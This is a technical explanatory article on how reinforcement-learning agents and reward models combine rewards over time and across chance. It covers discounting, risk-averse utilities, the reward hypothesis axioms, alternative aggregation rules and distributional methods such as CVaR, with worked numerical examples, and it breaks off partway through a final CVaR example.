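# How trained agents and reward models combine rewards over time and chance

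## Background: trajectories, returns and attitudes to risk

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program to make a series of decisions through trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes its situation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The situation then changes and the agent acts again. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and it is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely.

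An episode is one run of this process from start to finish, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's answer to a question. A trajectory is the ordered record of every state or observation, action and reward in an episode. One policy can produce many trajectories from the same start, because the policy's choices and the environment's responses may both be random. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a trajectory as the product of the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each next state. Training can change only the policy's action probabilities.

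To compare trajectories, one needs a single number for each. That number is the return, and in the standard definition it is a sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a γ below 1 keeps the discounted sum of rewards finite even if the interaction never ends, provided the rewards are bounded, and makes early rewards count for more than late ones. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to collect it sooner. The value function gives the expected return from a given state onwards under a given policy. Training usually aims to find the policy with the highest expected return.

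An agent can choose between two paths of three steps each. Path S gives rewards of 3, 3 and 3. Path R gives 6, 6, and then either 12 or −6 with equal chance. Without discounting, S always returns 9, while R returns either 24 or 6, which is 15 on average. An agent that maximises expected return chooses R, although half the time R returns less than S.

Discounting can change how risky this choice is, because the possible loss comes at the last step, where a strong discount shrinks it. At γ = 0.5, S is worth 5.25 and R is worth either 12 or 7.5, so R is better even if the last step goes badly. The same is true for any γ below about 0.77.

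### Where the rewards come from

In a video game, the programmer can use the score as the reward. No such score exists for a helpful answer or a good summary, so reinforcement learning from human feedback provides a substitute. Lambert describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can respond to a user's questions. They then collect human judgements of which answers are better and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

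Training on verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one; for code, it runs a set of tests. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Lambert's examples are Tülu 3, an open model trained on about 10,000 prompts at this stage, and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model trained with the same method at much larger scale. The last stage of R1's training combined verifiable rewards with reward models of human preference.

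Murphy also distinguishes outcome reward models, which give one score to the finished response, from process reward models, which score the partial response at each step, such as each line of a proof.

Much of this training uses very short episodes. In the standard set-up for human feedback, as Lambert explains, an episode consists of one prompt and one completion, developers usually set γ to 1, and the reward applies to the response as a whole, so there is only one reward to add up. Each new token (a word or piece of a word) joins the end of the text, so once the prompt is fixed, all the randomness comes from the model's own sampling. But when agents use tools or hold long conversations, rewards may arrive late and the environment may respond unpredictably.

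### Time, chance and tasks

Scoring a policy from individual rewards takes three steps. The first combines the rewards within a trajectory into a return, the second combines the returns of the possible trajectories into a value for the task, and the third combines the values for many tasks or prompts into an overall score. Usually the first step is a sum and the other two are averages.

It is easy to run these together, because the notation does. Murphy writes the objective for training a language model on single prompts as

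J(θ) = E[R(s, a)],

where θ stands for the network's parameters, s is a prompt drawn from the dataset and a is an answer drawn from the policy. One expectation sign covers both the luck of the prompt and the luck of the answer. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both score 0.5. A user who can try several times would much rather have the first model, at least on the second problem, and the average contains no trace of that difference.

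Summing and averaging are both linear, so under the usual rule they give the same result in either order. The expected sum of R equals the sum of its expected rewards, 6 + 6 + 3 = 15. The order matters if a curved function is applied anywhere in the calculation.

### Attitudes to risk

A gamble is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Its certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that an agent values as much as the gamble. The agent is risk-neutral if that amount equals the gamble's expected value, risk-averse if it is lower, and risk-seeking if it is higher.

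Expected utility theory accounts for attitudes to risk with a utility function u, which assigns a worth to each outcome. The agent ranks gambles by E[u(X)], the probability-weighted average of the utilities. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (2025) recounts von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that such a function exists for any agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms. The preferences determine the function except for its zero point and unit. Expected utility ranks gambles the same way as expected value only when u is a straight line. If u is concave, meaning that it flattens out as the amount grows, a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it, and the agent is risk-averse.

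Murphy calls maximising the expected sum of rewards an instance of maximising expected utility. That is correct if the return is itself the utility. If the return is an amount of money or some other resource, maximising its expected value is risk-neutral in that resource. A designer who wants an agent to be cautious about money can build that caution into the reward, for instance by setting the reward to the logarithm of the agent's final wealth. The agent would then be risk-averse in money but still risk-neutral in reward, so a claim that an agent is risk-averse needs to specify the quantity it refers to.

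The most convenient curved utility is the exponential one, u(x) = −exp(−αx), where α sets the degree of risk aversion. To find its certainty equivalent c, set the utility of c equal to the expected utility of the gamble, −exp(−αc) = −E[exp(−αX)], and solve:

c = −(1/α) ln E[exp(−αX)]

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets c as the amount of money with the same utility as the bet. Positive α means risk aversion, negative α means risk seeking, and as α approaches 0 the formula approaches the expected value. Some papers reverse the sign. In *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues, 2026), the parameter β equals −α, so negative β means risk aversion.

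For the two paths, without discounting, the formula gives:

| α | Certainty equivalent of R | Return of S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 18.6 | 9 | R |
| 0 (expected value) | 15 | 9 | R |
| 0.1 | 11.4 | 9 | R |
| 0.2 | 9.3 | 9 | R |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 9 | S |

The switch comes at an α of about 0.23. The agent with α = 0.1 is risk-averse, since it would swap the gamble for any sure amount above 11.4, but it still chooses R. So a single risky choice doesn't show that an agent is risk-neutral. As α grows further, the certainty equivalent of R falls towards 6, its worst return.

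For small α, the certainty equivalent is close to the mean minus α/2 times the variance. Jonnalagadda and colleagues give this approximation in their own notation. The variance of R is 81. At α = 0.1 the approximation gives 10.95, close to the true value of 11.4. At α = 0.5 it gives −5.25, which cannot be right because the gamble never returns less than 6.

Exponential utility is popular in reinforcement learning partly because adding a sure amount to every outcome raises the certainty equivalent by exactly that amount. At α = 0.5, the final step of R alone is worth about −4.6, and adding the 12 already collected gives 7.4 again. The agent can therefore evaluate the last step without keeping track of what it has earned so far, which most other curved utilities do not allow.

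When rewards are discounted, Jonnalagadda and colleagues distinguish a single certainty equivalent for the whole discounted return from a nested one, which the agent recomputes at every step for whatever follows. At α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, R is worth about 7.9 by the single method and 7.7 by the nested one. The nested method evaluates the last gamble at full size and then discounts the result. The single method gives a higher value because it discounts the gamble first, and a smaller gamble loses less value to risk aversion.

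An agent's preference also depends on whether it applies the utility function to the total return or to each reward. At α = 0.2, an agent that applies exponential utility to the total return narrowly prefers R, as the table shows. An agent that applies the same function to each reward separately and adds up the utilities prefers S, with −1.65 against −2.31 for R. The second agent is averse to a bad step even when earlier rewards more than offset it.

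### Two reasons for caution

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak describes two people who both prefer a sure $50 to a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob enjoys the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be certain of getting something than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory can represent both preferences only with a concave utility function. This fits Alice but misdescribes how much Bob values money, because his caution is about the gamble as a whole.

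Critics of expected-utility theory cite two well-known results. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that an expected-utility maximiser who turns down a coin-flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, at every level of wealth, must also turn down a coin-flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large, which hardly anyone would do. In the other result, due to Maurice Allais, most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The first preference requires 0.1u($5m) + 0.01u($0) to exceed 0.11u($1m), and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function u fits both.

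Defenders reply that the outcomes need a fuller description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, they treat ending with nothing after giving up a sure million as "$0 and regret", which is a different outcome from simply ending with nothing. The conflict then disappears, but someone has to decide when two outcomes that look alike count as different.

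Buchak's alternative leaves utilities alone and changes the weight of probabilities. In risk-weighted expected utility, a gamble with two outcomes is worth

u(low) + r(p) × [u(high) − u(low)],

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is smaller than p, the better outcome counts for less than its probability.

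An agent with linear utility and r(p) = p³ values R at 6 + 0.125 × 18 = 8.25, so it chooses S, just like the exponential agent with α = 0.5. Dividing every payment by ten distinguishes the two. The probability-weighting agent now values R at 0.825 against 0.9 for S, and still chooses S. The exponential agent values R at about 1.3 and switches to R, because it becomes less cautious as the stakes shrink. A test that offers gambles at only one scale cannot separate these agents, even if it offers hundreds of them.

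An agent can also transform both rewards and probabilities. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2014) sorts earlier work by whether it transforms rewards, probabilities or both. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose, belongs in the last group. It describes people as risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses, and says they tend to give too much weight to small probabilities.

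### Objective, evaluation and choice

A trained system's "attitude to risk" can refer to the formula that training optimises, the evaluations its networks have learned, or the choices it makes, and these may differ.

Suppose training maximises the expected sum of rewards, and the agent has tried R three times. There is a one in eight chance that all three tries ended in the bad outcome. A value network fitted only to those tries would estimate R's value as 6, and an agent that followed this estimate would choose S. The choice would look cautious even though the objective is risk-neutral, because the network underestimated R.

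A model can also look cautious because of a part of its objective that has nothing to do with risk. Developers who fine-tune language models usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Murphy derives the policy that maximises reward minus this penalty. It multiplies each option's starting probability by exp(reward/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the starting model chooses R 10% of the time, the rewards are the expected returns (15 for R and 9 for the other option), and β is 6. The trained model then chooses R only about 23% of the time. An observer might call it risk-averse, but it chooses R this rarely because the penalty keeps it close to the starting model.

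A reward model's scores may themselves favour caution. If human raters preferred hedged answers to bold ones, the reward model will tend to score hedged answers higher, and training that maximises the plain average of those scores will produce a model that writes cautiously. The scores also may not be utilities in the strict sense. Lambert points out that measured preferences may not be transitive and that they change with how the options appear on the screen, which is hard to reconcile with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

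Philosophers have a related dispute about what utility is in people. Buchak contrasts realists, who think utility measures a strength of desire that exists apart from any choice, with constructivists, who think it is only whatever quantity a person's choices maximise on average. Realists have little evidence of the strength of a person's desires beyond introspection, but researchers can often read out a trained agent's value estimate for each option and then observe which one it chooses.

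## Adding rewards over time: what a sum can express and what can replace it

Much of reinforcement learning rests on the idea that we can treat any goal or purpose as maximising an expected sum of rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton called this the reward hypothesis. Any goal that we can't treat this way requires a different rule for combining rewards. If the hypothesis is true, designers never need such a rule, because they can put anything peculiar about a goal into the rewards themselves.

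In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, but did not confirm or refute it. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which justify averaging over chance, and the fifth is a new axiom that justifies adding over time.

In their account, a goal is a preference between histories and between gambles over histories. A history is a finite trajectory of observations and actions, with no rewards assigned yet. Path R (6, 6, then 12 or −6) is an even gamble between two histories, and path S (3, 3, 3) is a single history. Policy A is better than policy B if, at every history length from some point on, the designer prefers the gamble A produces to the one B produces. This comparison also works for tasks that never end.

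### Four axioms about gambles

Completeness requires that, for every pair of gambles, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Liking apples and bananas equally well is indifference, so the axiom allows it. A person violates the axiom if they cannot say how a gain in justice compares with a gain in mercy.

Transitivity rules out cycles of preference. An agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must also prefer tea to water. If it preferred water to tea, each of the three drinks would be worse than another, and the agent would have nothing to maximise.

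Under the independence axiom, an outcome that two gambles share with the same probability doesn't affect which gamble you should prefer. Suppose you prefer an apple to a banana. One coin gives you an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and another coin with the same bias gives you a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. You should prefer to flip the apple coin, whatever the bias. The choices that Allais described break this axiom, since people change their ranking when a shared 89% chance of nothing becomes a shared 89% chance of $1 million.

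Continuity requires that if an agent prefers 24 to 9 and 9 to 6, some gamble between 24 and 6 is exactly as good to it as a sure 9. For a risk-neutral agent, this break-even gamble has a one-in-six chance of 24. An agent that rejects every gamble with any chance of a fatal crash has no break-even gamble, so it violates continuity.

Reasonable-looking goals can fail these tests. Bowling and colleagues give an example with a constraint on an average. For instance, a taxi company might want to earn as much as possible while keeping its expected safety score from going negative. Driving fast earns 1 and scores −1 for safety, and driving slowly earns 0 and scores +1. The company prefers an even mix of the two to always driving fast, which violates the constraint. Suppose each option is then mixed half and half with driving slowly. The even mix becomes one quarter fast driving and earns 0.25. Constant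 fast driving becomes one half fast driving, which satisfies the constraint and earns 0.5. The company's preference has reversed, so it violates independence, and no single utility function can represent its goal.

The four axioms give each history a utility, but on their own they allow these utilities to be any numbers, so a history's utility need not be the sum of rewards for its steps.

### A fifth axiom about time

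Write t for a single step (one observation and one action), and t·h for the history that begins with t and continues with h. Bowling and colleagues call their new axiom temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires that for any two futures A and B

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. Putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the gap between them, but only by a factor that depends on that step.

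An axiom about preferences cannot be stated in terms of utilities, so the formal version uses gambles. If γ(t) = 1, the agent must be indifferent between two flips of a fair coin. One gives t·A on heads and B on tails, and the other gives t·B on heads and A on tails. For other values of γ(t), the coin lands heads with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)).

Suppose the rewards are 6 for t, 12 for A and −6 for B. One flip then gives a total of 18 or −6, and the other gives 0 or 12. Both average 6, so an agent that maximises the expected total is indifferent between them. An agent that is risk-averse about the total prefers the flip between 0 and 12, which violates the axiom at γ(t) = 1.

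If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, the equation turns into a recursion:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here r(t), the utility of the step t by itself, serves as the reward. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if such a reward and discount exist. The reward is Markov, meaning it depends only on the latest observation and action.

Because the discount γ(t) can differ from step to step, one formula can cover several standard objectives. A discount of 1 at every step gives the plain total, and a constant below 1 gives the usual discounted return. A value of 0 marks the end of an episode, after which no rewards count. The preferences determine γ(t), so the designer cannot choose it freely.

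Some simple goals violate the fifth axiom. For example, a robot cook might have the goal of serving fish on one of two days and pasta on the other, in either order. A pasta day is then better than a fish day if the cook has just served fish, but worse if it has just served pasta. The difference in value between the same two futures changes sign, and multiplying by a number between 0 and 1 cannot do that. David Abel and colleagues published a counterexample of this type in 2021. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) explains their result, which is that for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. The difficulty disappears if the cook's state includes the previous day's dish.

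Abel and Ho also point out that the theorem depends on how one links preferences to rewards. Judging policies by which one is eventually better is a natural choice, but they expect other choices to lead to other results.

The theorem builds on two earlier ones. Silviu Pitis showed in 2019 that a fixed discount factor cannot capture every preference that seems rational, and gave conditions under which the discount may depend on the state and action. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh needed to add only one simple axiom to the four, memorylessness, which requires that the past not affect how the agent ranks its possible futures. Each step then has a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. They needed a stronger axiom, additivity, to get the plain sum, in which every multiplier is 1.

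The multipliers leave room for some aversion to risk. Take exponential utility with α = 0.1, shifted so that a total of zero has a utility of zero: u = 1 − exp(−0.1G), where G is the undiscounted return. Putting a reward x in front of a history gives

u(t·h) = (1 − exp(−0.1x)) + exp(−0.1x) × u(h),

which has the required form. On path R, a reward of 6 becomes a new reward of 0.45 with a multiplier of 0.55. The last step becomes 0.70 or −0.82, or −0.06 on average. Working backwards gives 0.45 + 0.55 × (0.45 + 0.55 × (−0.06)) = 0.68, against 0.59 for S. The agent chooses R, as it should at this mild degree of risk aversion, and it gets there by maximising an expected sum of new rewards. One detail separates the two theorems here. A negative reward produces a multiplier above 1, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh allow but Bowling and colleagues do not.

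### With a fixed discount, no curved utility fits

Most training software uses one discount factor throughout, and under that restriction rewards cannot express risk aversion. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) start with a choice between a sure return of 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0. The gamble is worth 5.5 on average, but a cautious designer might want the agent to take the 5. A square-root utility expresses this preference, since √5 is 2.24 and the gamble's expected utility is only 1.66. To build that utility into the rewards, the designer would need new rewards that make the return of every trajectory the square root of its old return.

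Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible. They show that if two Markov reward functions rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same way, and γ is at least 0.5, then one return must equal a positive constant times the other, plus a constant. This affine change does not alter the attitude to risk. Therefore, no Markov reward can turn the return into its exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utility, except in the trivial case where the original reward does not distinguish between policies.

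A machine with two buttons shows why. Button A gives a reward of 1, button B gives 0, and γ is 0.9. Pressing A only at the first step returns 1, pressing it only at the second returns 0.9, and pressing it at both returns 1.9. The square roots of these returns are 1, 0.95 and 1.38. To match the first square root, the new reward for A must be 1, and the reward for B must still be 0. But then the other two returns are again 0.9 and 1.9. The sum always adds 0.9 for pressing A at the second step, whereas the square root increases by less if A was also pressed at the first.

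Suppose there is no discounting, and an agent with square-root utility has already collected 100 when it chooses between 5 and the gamble. Taking the 5 gives a utility of √105, or about 10.25, and the gamble gives an average utility of 10.27. The agent should therefore gamble, although it should take the 5 if it has collected little. An agent that maximises an expected sum of Markov rewards has no reason to treat the two cases differently, unless the state shows how much it has collected.

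How much the theorem matters depends on what it means for a reward to express a task. If the task is just one desired policy, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, a reward of 1 for the desired action and 0 for any other is enough. Skalse and Abate require the reward to put all policies in the right order. Training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, they argue, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones that training does find.

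The theorem also covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that the environment makes impossible. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this matters. If the environment branches like a tree, so that each state has only one possible past, a designer can give each path any return by adjusting the reward at its end. The choice between S and R is a tree of this kind. But the designer has to know the whole tree in advance, and the same rewards could produce different behaviour in another environment. Skalse and Abate do not know whether the condition on γ is necessary, though in practice γ is usually at least 0.9.

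Similar limits apply to other goals. A single Markov reward can combine several reward functions only as a weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, it cannot express "do as well as possible on whichever objective is going worst". No single reward expresses "always be able to return to the start" in every environment, because what the agent can do depends on the environment as well as on what happens.

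### Letting the reward depend on the past

There is a simple way around all of this for any goal that satisfies the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the change in utility that it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

In the sum over a whole history, the intermediate utilities cancel, leaving the utility of the history. With square-root utility, an agent that receives 5 gets a reward of 2.24 if it had nothing before, but only 0.25 if it already had 100. The agent still maximises an expected sum, so in this sense the reward hypothesis still holds.

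Computing this reward generally requires a complete record of the past, and Bowling and colleagues note that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute it. With four possible observations at each step, there are more than a million possible observation sequences after ten steps. An agent that treats each history as a separate state will hardly ever visit the same state twice, so it has little chance to learn from experience.

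Even if the designer keeps track of past rewards, the agent may need to remember them too. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses 0 or 1. The designer wants a high average total but subtracts a penalty for its variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, choosing the opposite is better, but the agent can do this only if it knows what it received first.

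An agent rarely needs to remember the whole history. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the smallest memory that allows step-by-step evaluation. Two histories can share one memory state if they end in the same physical state, are equally good under every plan for the future, and stay equally good after any further step added to both. For a utility of the undiscounted total reward, the agent only needs to remember the reward accumulated so far, which several algorithms for risk-averse agents add to the state. If that utility is exponential, the agent doesn't need to remember the accumulated reward either.

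Reward machines apply the same idea to tasks with a few important events. A reward machine is an automaton that changes its internal state when one of these events occurs and outputs rewards according to that state. In a mining example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the machine outputs 1 for the final event if the agent has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. The reward is Markov once the machine's state is included, so the agent can use standard training methods. The original machines could output only fixed amounts, and the 2025 paper extends them to noisy rewards.

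### Replacing the sum

A designer can also keep the same rewards and combine them differently. In *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a computer can calculate many summaries of a list one item at a time if it keeps the right running values. To find the largest reward, it only has to keep the largest so far. To find the mean, it has to keep two numbers, such as the mean so far and the number of steps, because the next reward can change a mean of 5 over two steps much more than a mean of 5 over two hundred.

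| Rule | Numbers carried | Starting values | Update with a reward r | Final calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | sum s | 0 | r + γs | none |
| Maximum | largest m | −∞ | larger of r and m | none |
| Minimum | smallest k | +∞ | smaller of r and k | none |
| Range | m and k | −∞ and +∞ | update both | m − k |
| Mean | count n, sum s | 0 and 0 | n + 1, s + r | s/n |
| Variance | n, s, sum of squares q | 0, 0 and 0 | n + 1, s + r, q + r² | q/n − (s/n)² |

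Some summaries do not fit the scheme. The median, for instance, cannot be updated exactly with a fixed amount of memory, because any earlier reward might turn out to be the middle one.

The maximum and minimum also have discounted versions, which multiply the carried number by γ at each update. When rewards are positive, discounting can make a reward the minimum only because it comes later. At γ = 0.5, for example, the three equal rewards of path S count as 3, 1.5 and 0.75, so the last one is the minimum.

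Reinforcement learning can use these updates in the Bellman equation, the standard method for calculating the value of a state from the value of the next one. With a fixed policy and no randomness, the usual equation is v(s) = r + γv(s′), where s′ is the next state. Tang and colleagues replace the addition with whichever update the rule requires. For the minimum, the value of a state is the smaller of the immediate reward and the value of the next state. For the mean, each state stores a count and a sum, and the agent divides the sum by the count only to compare options. The calculation works backward from the end of the episode, where the stored numbers have their initial values.

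This evaluates a fixed policy correctly, but finding the best policy is harder. The usual method picks the best continuation from each state, which assumes that a better continuation always gives a better whole. That is true of the sum, the maximum and the minimum, but not of the mean. Suppose an agent has just received 0 and can now take either a single reward of 4 or three rewards of 3. The single 4 has the higher mean from this point on, but over the whole episode it gives a mean of 2, while the three 3s give 2.25. Tang and colleagues derive their equation for a policy that is at least as good as any other from every state, and no such policy exists in this example.

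An agent that maximises the expected minimum reward satisfies the first four axioms, with the smallest reward as its utility, but violates the fifth. If two futures have smallest rewards of 12 and 7, adding a step with a reward of 6 before each removes the gap between them, because the smallest reward is then 6 in both. If their smallest rewards are 3 and 2, adding the same step leaves the gap unchanged. The step would need a discount of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so no Markov reward can reproduce the agent's preferences.

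### The order of averaging and combining

Averaging over chance before or after combining rewards over time gives the same result for a sum, but the order matters for the other rules. The expected rewards on path R are 6, 6 and 3, and the table compares the two orders.

| Rule | Path S | R, good ending | R, bad ending | R: combine, then average | R: average, then combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
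| Sum | 9 | 24 | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Minimum | 3 | 6 | −6 | 0 | 3 |
| Maximum | 3 | 12 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

An agent that maximises the expected minimum chooses S, by 3 to 0. If it averages the rewards before taking the minimum, the two paths tie at 3, and the possible loss of 6 no longer counts against R. If the agent uses the maximum instead, it chooses R in either order, but by a smaller margin when it averages first.

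The expected minimum is never higher than the minimum of the expected rewards, and the expected maximum is never lower than the maximum of the expected rewards. Averaging first can therefore make a cautious rule less cautious and an optimistic rule less optimistic. This error matters especially to a designer who uses the minimum to guard against disasters, because a step that is usually fine but occasionally disastrous can look acceptable on average.

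This mistake is easy to make in practice. A value network normally learns to predict an average, so for the last step of R it predicts 3. One step earlier, the update takes the smaller of 6 and 3, but the −6 has already been averaged into the 3. According to Tang and colleagues, an early method for maximising the largest reward, published by Quah and Quek in 2006, made the same mistake of swapping the two operations.

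Tang and colleagues regard both orders as legitimate objectives for different purposes. To get the expected minimum or maximum, they suggest learning the whole distribution of the combined reward and averaging only at the end.

### What agents learn under other rules

Tang and colleagues tested their method with modified versions of three standard training algorithms. In a three-by-four grid, each step carried a small penalty and the goal gave a positive reward. The agent ignored the penalties and favoured short routes to the goal when using the discounted maximum, but became cautious about penalised squares when using the discounted minimum.

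The results in physics simulations were less clear-cut. In Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, the ordinary discounted sum produced balanced landings. With the maximum, the agent used its engines aggressively and sometimes crashed, while with the minimum it descended carefully. Subtracting the variance of the rewards from their sum kept the craft in the air until the episode ended. Good and bad landings both bring unusually large rewards or penalties, so the agent could keep the variance down by not landing.

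In Hopper, a one-legged robot learns to move forward without falling over. Training the agent to maximize the minimum reward failed here because the lowest reward in an episode usually came from the penalty for using the motors, so the agent stopped using them and promptly fell. Hopper's designers chose rewards meant to be summed, so that progress can outweigh a small penalty for effort. Under the minimum, progress at one step cannot make up for effort at another. Changing the rule can therefore mean redesigning the rewards as well, which Tang and colleagues hoped to avoid.

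In their most practical test, an agent divided its money among 11 sectors of the S&P 500 stock index, using data from 2006 to 2021. It aimed for a high Sharpe ratio, which is the mean return divided by the standard deviation of returns. An agent can compute this ratio from the three numbers that the variance requires, even though the ratio is not a sum of rewards. For each of ten periods, the researchers trained agents on five years of data, used the next year for validation and tested them on the year after that.

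| Method | Sharpe ratio in the test years (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step approximation of the Sharpe ratio as the reward | 0.29 ± 1.22 |
| Change in the ratio at each step as the reward | 0.48 ± 0.79 |
| Recursive aggregation | 1.12 ± 0.92 |

The new method had the best or nearly the best result in eight of the ten test years. The differences between methods are large, but the results also vary widely, and the researchers trained only five agents per period with each method.

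It is also not quite clear what these agents maximised. The investment experiment used PPO, a common algorithm that trains a policy to choose actions partly at random. Tang and colleagues say that the version of PPO they used in another experiment effectively averages the rewards before combining them. If the same is true of the investment agents, they did not maximise the expected Sharpe ratio of a trajectory, although the test measured the ratio each agent achieved.

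## Judging the whole spread of returns instead of the average

Two policies can have the same average return but very different worst cases, and an agent that learns only averages cannot tell them apart. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns the probability of each possible return. Tang and colleagues suggested this approach for getting an expected minimum or maximum right, and many methods for training cautious agents build on it.

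The agent learns the random return Z(s, a), which is the return it will collect if it takes action a in state s and then keeps to its policy. The mean of Z(s, a) is the ordinary value of the action. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, give the Bellman equation for Z, which has the same shape as the usual one:

Z(s, a) = r + γZ(s′, a′)

The reward r and the next state s′ are random, and a′ is the action the policy takes in s′. The equals sign means both sides have the same probability distribution. On path R without discounting, the return from the last step is 12 or −6 with equal chance. The step before adds 6 to both, giving 18 or 0, and the first step adds another 6, giving 24 or 6.

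### How a network represents a distribution

C51, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2017, represents a distribution by categories. The designer chooses a lowest and a highest return and places 51 values at equal distances between them, and the network outputs a probability for each value. *Plasticine* (2025) gives the general formula for N values:

zᵢ = V_min + (i − 1)(V_max − V_min)/(N − 1)

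With a range from −10 to 40, the values are the whole numbers in that range.

*On Practical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one update. After observing a reward and the next state, the agent finds the next action with the highest mean return. It multiplies each of the 51 values for that action by γ and adds the reward. The results usually fall between the allowed values, as *Stop Regressing* (2024) explains, so the agent must move the probabilities back onto those values. If the reward is 6 and γ is 0.9, a return of 12 becomes 16.8. The agent then gives 20% of that return's probability to 16 and 80% to 17, which keeps the mean at 16.8. Finally, it adjusts the network to bring its prediction closer to the new distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. According to *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), such methods converge only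 if the whole update, including the move back onto the allowed values, brings different estimates closer together.

Quantile methods fix the probabilities and learn the values. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) describes the best-known one, QR-DQN, whose network outputs N returns that each have probability 1/N. With N = 4, the correct output for path R is 6, 6, 24 and 24. To learn the return that 10% of cases fall below, the agent raises its estimate slightly whenever it observes a higher return and lowers it nine times as much whenever it observes a lower one. These changes balance when 10% of the returns lie below the estimate. The designer doesn't have to guess the range of returns in advance. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives this as one reason for the move from categories to quantiles, and the large number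 of categories that C51 usually needs as another.

The usual distributional agent still takes the action with the highest mean return, as Théate and Ernst point out. It may have learned that path R returns either 24 or 6, but it picks R because R's mean of 15 is more than 9. To make the agent cautious, the designer has to change the rule for choosing actions. Designers mostly choose distributional methods because learning the whole distribution tends to improve average performance, as it did when C51 outperformed the standard DQN algorithm on Atari games.

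### Averaging over the worst cases

The most common replacement for the mean is conditional value at risk, or CVaR. CVaR at level τ is the average return over the worst fraction τ of cases. It equals the mean at τ = 1 and approaches the worst possible return as τ approaches 0.

For path R at τ = 0.75, the worst 75% of cases consist of every bad ending (50%) and half of the good ones (25%). Their average is (0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 24)/0.75 = 12.

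| τ | CVaR of R | CVaR of S | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 9 | S |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 | S |
| 0.6 | 9 | 9 | either |
| 0.75 | 12 | 9 | R |
| 1 | 15 | 9 | R |

At any level up to 0.5, R's good ending doesn't count, so the agent would still choose S if that ending returned 2,400 instead of 24. Designers who care about both the tail and the average often combine the two. Théate and Ernst score each action by w times its mean plus (1 − w) times a tail measure such as CVaR. With a tail of 50% or less, R scores 15w + 6(1 − w), so the agent chooses R if w is above one third.

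CVaR is a special case of Buchak's risk-weighted rule in which utility is linear and the function r(p) is 0 until p reaches 1 − τ, then rises in a straight line to 1. Because utility is linear, multiplying all rewards by ten never changes a CVaR agent's choice.

### A plan that looks wrong halfway through

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example that shows the main difficulty with CVaR. The agent's situation depends on a fair coin flip. On tails, the agent receives 10 and has no choice to make. On heads, it can decline a gamble and receive 0, or accept it for a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of −50.

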